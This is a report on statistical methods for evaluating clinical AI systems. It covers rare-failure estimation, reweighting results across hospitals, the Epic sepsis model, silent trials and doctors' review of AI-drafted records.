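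Which method came out best depended on the cost of each kind of error. One scoring rule gives a loss of

q/q̂ − ln(q/q̂) − 1,

where q is the true probability and q̂ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Parulekar and Liu add a small constant that keeps it finite. Under rules like this one, the method that overestimates could win. A hospital deciding whether a system is safe enough to use would probably prefer that kind of error, and should never accept an estimate of zero from importance sampling as evidence that a failure cannot happen.

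*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics to study rare outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) offers another way to build a failure-prone model for importance sampling.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

The methods above estimate a failure rate for the case or population they sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts how bad the worst case will be once a system has handled many more cases than the test contained. It uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

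The method starts with an estimate of p(x) for every test case and converts it to a score:

ψ(x) = −ln(−ln p(x)).

A higher failure probability gives a higher score. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the high end. If ψ(n) is the score that one case in n exceeds, then

−ln n = a × ψ(n) + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n and convert the result back into a probability.

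For example, suppose that 1 test patient in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1%. The corresponding values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in patients multiplies −ln p by two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives 3.07, or a probability of 4.6%, for the worst of 10,000 patients. Applying it once more forecasts that the worst of 100,000 patients would have about a 13% chance of failure on each run, although no patient in the test had a probability close to that.

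Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of thousands on average.

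Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be extremely small. A smaller test sampled 100 to 500 outputs for each request and counted any answer containing a key term. These probabilities were larger, and the average error was about 1.5-fold. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of requests that would trigger a failure on more than a chosen fraction of runs, with an average error of six- to sevenfold. That forecast is probably the most useful one for a hospital, because it concerns patients on whom the system fails repeatedly.

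All the forecasts assume that future cases come from the same population as the test cases. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or their requests change. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their importance sampling estimates, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst of the other 70%. The predictions were accurate. However, the random split put rewordings of the same requests into both parts, which made this easier than forecasting for new patients.

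The method also needs failure probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because the score is infinite at either end. It cannot be used on a deterministic system, which either always or never fails on a given patient. For others, estimating p(x) from 100 runs on each of 1,000 patients would cost $500,000 at the $5 per graded run assumed earlier. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on cases that are unlikely to be among the worst, or using importance sampling to estimate failure probabilities.

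### What a hospital could use

| Method | What it needs | What a hospital usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over outputs | The probability of each output under the original and altered models | Only for open models that it or its vendor runs |
| Cross-entropy method over cases | Cases described by features, with known chances of selection | Coded records, but less often usable free text |
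| Nested events | A finely graded severity score and a way to make small changes to cases | Coarse harm grades, and few realistic synthetic patients |
| Extreme-value forecasts | A representative test set and many runs per case | A suitable sample of records, but rarely the budget to grade the runs |

All four also need a grader that raises very few false alarms, since false alarms can outnumber real failures this rare. Importance sampling makes this worse, because a false alarm on a heavily weighted output can dominate the estimate.

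Brief searches of PubMed and preprints found no published use of any of the four methods on a clinical AI system. Both Angell et al. and Kim et al. name medicine as an area for future work. Clinical evaluations still count failures directly, which is adequate when failures are common. In the Beijing emergency-medicine study, Liu et al. found overall failure rates of 7.6% to 30.4% across six models, so they did not need to search for rare events.

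The easiest method for a hospital to adopt is importance sampling over its own patient records. It works with any product, even one whose internal workings are secret, and calculating the weights requires only a list of patients and the chance of selecting each one. Grading takes the most effort. The NHS medication study used an open model, so a team with similar access could also estimate p(x) for a few dangerous cases from the model's output probabilities. Angell and colleagues tested only single messages, and only models that answer without first reasoning at length. They give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but have not tried them. Testing a whole consultation would also require a simulated patient, as a replay does.

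## Applying one hospital's results at another

Few hospitals have the resources for tests on this scale, so most begin with results from the vendor or from another hospital. If those results give a failure rate for each stratum, an evaluator can correct for differences in case mix by weighting each rate by that stratum's share of local patients. Other differences between hospitals change how often the system fails on the same kind of patient, and an evaluator can detect those changes only by testing the system on local cases.

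### Reweighting by case mix

Let wₛ be the share of the new hospital's patients who belong to stratum s, and μₛ the failure rate in that stratum at the original hospital. The predicted failure rate at the new hospital is

μ_new = Σ wₛ × μₛ.

Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of routine patients and 4% of dialysis patients.

| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients on dialysis | 5% | 20% |
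| Contribution of routine patients | 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095% | 0.80 × 0.1% = 0.08% |
| Contribution of dialysis patients | 0.05 × 4% = 0.20% | 0.20 × 4% = 0.80% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.295% | 0.88% |

The failure rate triples although the system has not changed. The new hospital can work this out before running the system, just by counting its own dialysis patients, but not if the vendor publishes only the overall rate of 0.295%.

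The prediction assumes that the failure rate within each stratum is the same at both hospitals. Ordinary differences between hospitals can break this assumption. British laboratories report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in micromoles per litre, while American ones mostly use milligrams per decilitre, so the same result is reported as 442 in one country and 5 in the other. A system that expects one unit may misjudge every patient whose results come in the other. Record layout can have a similar effect if one hospital lists stopped medicines separately and another leaves them among the current ones. Notes in another language or films from another make of scanner also change the system's input, even when the patients are the same.

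Differences in how hospitals deliver care also matter. A model may depend on a blood test that one emergency department gives every patient on arrival and another gives only to patients who look ill. The same advice can be right in one place and wrong in another because local guidelines differ. In AusClinBench, for example, models gave foreign rules. Patients in the same stratum can also differ between hospitals in ways that nobody recorded. For example, dialysis patients may be mostly stable outpatients at one hospital and mostly in intensive care at another.

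### Telling the kinds of shift apart

When a system does worse at a new hospital, the cause may be a case-mix shift (different shares of each kind of patient), a prevalence shift (the condition the system looks for is more or less common) or a change in how the system fails on the same kind of patient. A hospital can plan for a different case mix, but a system that misreads the local records needs repair.

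Case mix is the easiest to check. The evaluator compares the strata at the two hospitals, reweights the original results to the new hospital's case mix, and sees how much of the gap in failure rates disappears. Suppose clinicians grade a large sample at the new hospital and find a failure rate of 1.5%. Case mix explains the rise from 0.295% to 0.88%, which leaves 0.62 percentage points unexplained. If routine patients still fail at 0.1%, the failure rate among dialysis patients must have risen from 4% to 7.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the evaluator would need about 850 dialysis patients from each hospital.

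Prevalence shift mainly affects what an alarm means. Let π be the share of patients who have the condition, and let Se and Sp now be the clinical system's own sensitivity and specificity. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is

π × Se / (π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)).

If a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, 27% of its alarms are correct when 2% of patients have the condition, and 82% are correct when 20% do. The overall failure rate rises only from 5.1% to 6.0%. To check whether prevalence explains a difference between hospitals, the evaluator calculates sensitivity and specificity separately at each one. If both are unchanged, prevalence accounts for the difference. Adjusting for prevalence uses the same reweighting formula, with sick and healthy patients as the two strata, but a hospital can't look up in advance which patients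 belong to which.

Sensitivity can also change between hospitals because their sick patients differ. For example, the hip-fracture program that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested would have a lower sensitivity at a hospital where subtle fractures are more common. The evaluator should therefore look for a missing stratum, such as subtle fractures, before concluding that the system behaves differently.

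If a gap remains within a stratum, re-entering some of the original hospital's patient records in the new hospital's layout and units can help find its source. The evaluator runs the system several times on both versions of each record. If failures appear only in the new layout, the input format is causing them. If the system does equally well on both versions, the more likely explanation is that the new hospital's patients differ in some way the strata do not capture.

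### Thin strata and lost precision

Reweighting one hospital's results to match another's patients magnifies the uncertainty about groups that were rare in the original test but are common at the new hospital. Suppose the original hospital tested 400 random patients, 20 of them on dialysis, and found no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75% overall but 14% for dialysis patients. If a fifth of the new hospital's patients are on dialysis, that group alone could contribute 0.20 × 14%, or 2.8 percentage points, to the overall failure rate, so the same test supports a weaker claim there.

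The obvious remedy is to test more dialysis patients, since about 600 without a failure would reduce the stratum's possible contribution at the new hospital to 0.1 percentage points. Merging the stratum with a larger one, such as all patients with kidney disease, gives a narrower bound but is right only if the two groups fail equally often. Statistical models that pull the estimate for a small group towards the average have the same weakness, and they do most harm when that group's failure rate is far from the average. If the original test had no dialysis patients at all, no weighting can help, and the new hospital should not use the system on them until someone has tested it on such patients.

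Even when every stratum has some patients and some failures, weighting costs precision. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a rule for estimating how much. If each patient i has weight wᵢ, the effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

An original test might include 3,000 patients, 150 of them on dialysis. If 20% of the new hospital's patients are on dialysis, each dialysis patient in the test gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each routine patient gets 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The formula then gives an effective sample size of about 2,040, as if about a third of the patients had dropped out.

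That figure is too optimistic here. Kish's rule assumes that results vary about as much in every stratum, but nearly all of this system's failures are in the heavily weighted stratum. Calculated directly, the standard error of the 0.88% prediction is 0.32 percentage points. A random sample of only about 830 patients at the new hospital would give an equally precise estimate.

Weighting on many features at once can make the estimate much less reliable. If 10% of the new hospital's patients take a drug that only 6 of the 3,000 test patients took, each of those six gets a weight of 50. The effective sample size falls to about 520, and those six patients account for a tenth of the estimate. An evaluator should check the largest weights before trusting a reweighted estimate.

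### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each inpatient every 15 minutes for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

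*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. At the study's alert threshold, it raised an alarm in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that only 12% of the alarms were correct, and that individual clinicians could hardly have discovered this because they see alerts one patient at a time.

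Epic's results and Michigan's differed partly because the two used different reference standards. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) evaluated another sepsis model in a single health system and found that its accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition. Anyone comparing results from two hospitals should first check that both used the same definition of the condition.

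Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. It would, but it would also have missed more cases. Changing the threshold cannot improve the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

Later studies showed how much the original model's performance depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common and patients had more conditions at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

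Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. The best evidence on it comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems immediately after each switched to the new version. They used one definition of sepsis throughout and, for comparison, set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

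| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

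These figures reflect different kinds of shift. A slightly smaller share of the model's alarms were correct at MetroHealth than in Oregon, even though its false alarm rate among non-septic patients was only a third as high. Prevalence explains the low share of correct alarms at MetroHealth. If the hospital had Oregon's sepsis rate and the same error rates, about half of its alarms would be correct. Prevalence alone cannot explain the difference between false alarm rates of 4% and 17%. Wong and colleagues attribute that difference partly to the patients, because the model did better where more of the sepsis had begun before admission and worse at the two sites that were purely specialist referral centres.

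A hospital like Michigan's that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last row of the table also matters because the model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they obtain one. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught from 60% to 42% in Michigan, but only to 54% at Emory.

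The new version did better than the original at all four sites, where the original had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Each site had tuned the new version first, so the study does not show how it performs untuned. The live alerts may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis, which would inflate the model's measured performance, although sepsis rates did not rise after the switch. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

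Results may not carry over even between services in the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) examined nine services within one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that difference may reflect the number of patients in each service, since smaller groups produce fewer significant results. Fixed scoring rules were nevertheless less accurate in services where their variables were more weakly associated with sepsis, while machine learning models lost less accuracy.

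### A chest X-ray model that recognised hospitals

A model can also do well in testing by learning which hospital a patient came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new films from both places and on films from an Indiana hospital system that supplied no training data. The three sources supplied 158,323 films in all.

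| Training films | AUC on new films from the same source | AUC at the other large source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both together | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled films, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. The pooled figure was higher than either because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, regardless of what the films showed, gave an AUC of 0.861.

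Networks could easily exploit this. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of a film, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner were a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored one department's films with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% of portable films, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a network built for that hospital alone could have used the scanner to help predict pneumonia.

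To test whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled artificial groups of 10,000 patients from each source, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both sources had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from the same sources and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When they raised Mount Sinai's rate to 9.9% and cut the NIH's to 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on films from the same sources but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The apparent gain therefore came from recognising which hospital a film came from.

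The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of its 3,807 films showed pneumonia. The sources also labelled their films differently. Mount Sinai's method counted a film as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of the gap in prevalence reflects labelling. Of the three networks, the one trained on both sources still had the highest AUC in Indiana, although the confidence intervals overlap. Training on several hospitals' data may well be useful, but expecting 0.931 at a new hospital would be a mistake. An evaluator can avoid it by reporting each hospital's result separately.

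Zech and colleagues built their networks for a simulated screening task, using the design of an earlier research model called CheXNet, so there was no clinical product to correct. Other systems have repeatedly shown the weakness they described. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which most deep-learning models did worse on outside data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Disorders* (2026) found that accuracy and sensitivity sometimes fell by 10 to 30 percentage points when researchers trained a model on one database and tested it on another.

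Results sometimes hold steady or improve on outside patients. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review of AI for a cancer of the eye, describes three models whose AUCs went from 0.864 to 0.931, from 0.885 to 0.880 and from 0.849 to 0.861 on such patients. The review suggests that the first model's improvement may reflect differences between the two groups of patients, in which case a third hospital might not see the same improvement.

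A model's performance can also drop over time at the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on X-rays collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022. A lucky split of the first set into training and test X-rays could also produce such a gap, so they split it again in 200 different ways.

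### One outside test or repeated local ones

Researchers agree that performance varies between hospitals but disagree about what to do about it. For many years, the standard was external validation, in which researchers test a finished model on data from one or more outside hospitals. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. They argue that researchers often choose outside datasets because the data are available, not because the patients resemble those on whom hospitals will use the model. They also question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, since many models use information about how a hospital works. They add that a model's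 usefulness depends on what local staff do with its output, which no outside dataset records.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, observe that patients and measurements vary between places and over time, and conclude that the field needs more and better validation studies, together with monitoring and updating. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool that hospitals will use beyond the place where it was developed, and says researchers must repeat it as patients and practices change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) suggests that a hospital building a model for itself could rely on local tests, including a silent trial, but that a model meant for many hospitals would also need external validation.

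The Epic study supports local testing, since no one site's threshold or false-alarm rate would have suited the other three. It also illustrates a difficulty with local tuning, which is that once every hospital has its own version of a model, results from one are weaker evidence about the version at the next. Purely local testing can also miss problems that would show up on outside data. For example, the X-ray network would have been approved at 0.931 if it had been tested only on new films from its two training sources.

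Many hospitals do not test AI models on local data, or do not test them thoroughly. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of American hospitals. Among those using predictive AI in 2024, 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some of their models on local data, and 71% had checked all or most, up from 63% a year earlier. For bias, 57% had checked all or most. Accuracy testing was much more common at hospitals in multi-hospital systems (76%) than at independent ones (41%); these figures appear to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Healthcare Dive reported on a study of the previous year's survey, which found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test.

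These figures probably overstate how much testing happens at each hospital. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited did not respond. The question also allowed data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because its parent organisation had tested the model at a large one. In a smaller 2026 survey by the Pittsburgh hospital system UPMC and the firm KLAS Research, 92% of more than two dozen health-system leaders said they evaluated outside AI tools before using them. Their methods ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots, and only 44% had a dedicated platform for testing.

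Chang and colleagues asked about models that produce risk scores and similar predictions, so their figures do not show how many hospitals test language models, which have spread quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Hospitals that tested predictive models thoroughly on site were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than to be using it already. A further study, which had appeared by October 2026, is titled *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

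### What a small hospital can do

A test costs about the same whatever the hospital's size, which is the main obstacle for a small hospital. At the $25 per case assumed earlier for a record, a reference answer and one graded run, the 2,995 cases needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost about $75,000 each time the hospital ran the test.

A small hospital may not have enough patients to validate a model itself. Estimating a sepsis model's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 sepsis cases, or about 5,000 encounters at MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8%. MetroHealth sees that many in less than three weeks, but a hospital a fiftieth of its size would need about two and a half years, by which time the vendor may have changed the model. Requiring every hospital to run a full local validation would therefore either keep small hospitals from using these systems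 or produce tests too small to give precise estimates.

A small hospital can instead predict its failure rate from a large test done elsewhere, then check the prediction with a small local test. In the dialysis example, reweighting predicts a failure rate of 0.88%. The hospital decides in advance to investigate if it finds seven or more failures, then runs the system on 300 random local patients. If the prediction is right, it should expect two or three failures, and the chance of seven or more is only about 2%. If the true rate is 3%, that chance is about 80%. A test of 300 cases would cost roughly $7,500 on the same assumptions.

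Such a check will catch a large problem, such as a system that misreads the local laboratory's units, but it will usually miss a rise from 0.88% to 1.5%. Several small hospitals with the same record system and similar patients could combine their cases to find smaller changes. They should still list each hospital's failures separately, because a fault at one hospital might not show in the combined average.

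## Measuring failures and harm in live use

In a local test, evaluators grade the system's outputs before anyone has acted on them. Once the system is in use, they can also observe what staff do with a wrong output and what happens to the patient.

### From failure to harm

A wrong output usually has to get past a clinician before it can hurt anyone. Let F mean that the system fails, M that the clinician misses the failure, and H that the patient comes to harm as a result. Then

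P(harm) = P(F) × P(M | F) × P(H | F and M).

P(M | F) is the share of failures that clinicians miss, and P(H | F and M) is the share of those missed failures that harm the patient. The formula is correct, but evaluators can easily misuse it by multiplying an average miss rate from one study by an average harm rate from another. Doing so assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot and equally dangerous.

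Suppose a system writes 10,000 drafts and 200 of them contain an error. Half of the errors are obvious and half are plausible.

| | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 100 | 100 | – |
| Chance that the clinician misses the error | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Chance of harm if the clinician misses it | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Patients harmed | 0.5 | 20 | – |

Multiplying the averages gives 200 × 45% × 15% = 13.5 harmed patients, but the true number is 20.5. Most of the errors that clinicians miss are plausible ones, so about 23% of missed errors cause harm, rather than 15%. The chance that a clinician misses an error and the chance that a missed error causes harm probably rise together in practice, because an error that looks right to the doctor is likely to look right to the pharmacist and the patient too.

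Assuming that checks are independent is much less accurate when the system repeats its errors. Suppose a doctor checks a patient's prescription renewal every month and misses half of all errors. If the checks were independent, the doctor would miss an error repeated every month in all twelve checks only once in 4,096 times. But if the doctor misses the same half of errors every month, half of the repeated errors will last the whole year. A second doctor with the same training wouldn't help much. A repeated error may also be harder to notice because it matches last month's recommendation.

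### Errors that doctors sign

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that measured which errors reviewing doctors catch. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department into two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge papers from the usual templates. For the other group, a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the papers, and a doctor edited and signed them. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

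Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They missed 4 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record (18%, 95% interval about 5% to 40%) and 16 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (73%, 95% interval about 50% to 89%). An abbreviation such as "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, so a wrong expansion still reads like ordinary medical prose. The samples are small, but if the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 trials. A combined miss rate of 45% would overstate how often doctors missed unsupported additions and understate how often they missed wrong expansions.

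No discrepancy in the final records was rated seriously consequential. For the 58 records with AI drafts, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 5%. Families understood the papers equally well in both groups. These findings call for caution mainly because the trial took place at one hospital, nearly a quarter of the randomised children were missing from the analysis, and nobody measured the children's later health.

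Yesil warns against measuring safety by the number of edits. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study at the New York hospital system in which trainee doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-written discharge summaries, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. NYU Langone has since linked facts in the AI summaries to their sources. Frequent edits are also hard to interpret. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also moved text between headings and turned paragraphs into lists.

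Asking the doctors who used the drafts has a similar weakness, because they can't report errors they didn't notice. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes a hospital pilot covering 384 discharges, in which detailed safety feedback was available for only 100 summaries.

A better method is to save every draft before the doctor sees it, have someone else find the errors in a random sample, and count how many remain in the signed version. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital with a similar design, in which doctors edited AI drafts for simulated patients and researchers kept the unedited drafts as a separate comparison group. With simulated patients, evaluators can also plant dangerous errors, which would be unethical in a real record.

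The auditors will miss some errors too. If one auditor finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 40 × 30/24 = 50. They found 46 between them, so they both missed about four. But this estimate also assumes that the auditors find errors independently. If they both overlook the same plausible errors, they will have missed more than four.

### A summary tool inside the patient record

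Even a doctor who catches most errors may let several through if each draft contains many. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated an Epic tool that summarises a hospital patient's notes inside the record. The study covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters at Mount Sinai's seven-hospital system in New York, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

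The researchers built an automated detector that splits each summary into single statements and flags those it judges to be hallucinated. In 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary. When checked against physicians on 295 statements, the detector disagreed with them on nine (96.95% agreement). If it made errors equally often in the other summaries, the true hallucination rate would be between about 8.7% (if all nine were false alarms) and 14.8% (if all nine were missed hallucinations). The true rate could fall outside this range, because the 295 statements came from only five summaries.

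The 11.79% is a share of statements, not patients, and does not account for severity or omissions. The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, and the unused notes may have contained something the doctor needed. But long records contain a lot of repetition, so an evaluator would have to check what was missing before treating the low percentage as a failure.

When the tool generated a second summary, the two had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Some of these differences may have been appropriate if the record had changed in between. But an auditor can't reconstruct what a doctor saw by running the tool again, so the hospital has to store the text that was on the screen.

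In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians said they would be comfortable relying on the output with little checking. Several false statements per summary are much more dangerous if nearly half of readers barely check them.

### Running a system silently

A silent trial, in which treating staff never see the output, works as follows:

1. Fix the model version, settings, alert threshold and definition of failure, and decide in advance what result would be good enough to go live.
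2. Connect the system to the live record, so that it runs at the moment when staff would use it and has only the information available then.
3. Store every input and output with the time and version, and hide the outputs from treating staff. Count the occasions when the system produced nothing or answered too late.
4. Choose outputs for review at random, taking a larger share of the alerts and of any strata that worry clinicians.
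5. Have clinicians judge each case before they see the output, which avoids the anchoring that probably inflated agreement in the NHS medication study. Where a later diagnosis will settle the matter, wait for it.
6. Calculate the failure rate overall and in each stratum, weighting each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of selection.
7. If the results lead to a change in the system, test the changed version on new patients.

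For example, suppose the system raises alerts on 400 of 8,000 patients. Clinicians review 200 of the patients with alerts and 400 of the 7,600 without. Each reviewed patient with an alert then represents 2 patients, and each reviewed patient without an alert represents 19. If the clinicians find 80 wrong alerts in the first group and 4 sick patients the system missed in the second, the estimate is 80 × 2 + 4 × 19 = 236 failures, or about 3% of patients.

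The plan should also name someone outside the treating team to watch for emergencies. If a silent system flags what looks like an untreated bleed, the hospital can't ethically withhold the result until the trial ends.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* explains that a silent trial adds to a test on old records because live data reflect the case mix, image quality and working conditions the system will face. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* adds that a silent trial can estimate how many alerts staff will receive, which affects whether they keep reading them.

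*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for recognising obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes an infant's kidney swell. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but only 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial, where no infant's treatment depended on its predictions. The researchers found that the distribution of the infants' ages and of the affected side had changed, as had the image format. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. Testing on further patients was important because a model repaired to suit one group can easily look good on that group.

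Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London used a longer silent period for a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024, and that the researchers compared the predictions with the actual stays month by month. With about 175 admissions a month, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a monthly breakdown can reveal a sharp drop in accuracy but not a slow decline.

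A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would catch the AI's failures or follow its good advice, because nobody acts on the output. It also can't establish savings in workload or reporting time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* notes. Methods for silent trials vary a good deal. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, cites work by Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) that found no formal guidance for silent trials and inconsistent use of the term.

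### Cancers that appear between screenings

A randomised trial measures what happens to patients when staff use the system, so it doesn't require multiplying estimates for each link in the chain. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them look for signs of cancer.

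The main outcome was interval cancers, which are breast cancers that doctors diagnosed after a screening had not detected them, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Some of these cancers grow after the mammogram and so are not failures, but chance should divide those about equally between the groups.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
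| Approximate number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher (p = 0.41). The precision of this comparison depends on the number of interval cancers, about 175 here, and hardly at all on the number of healthy women. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

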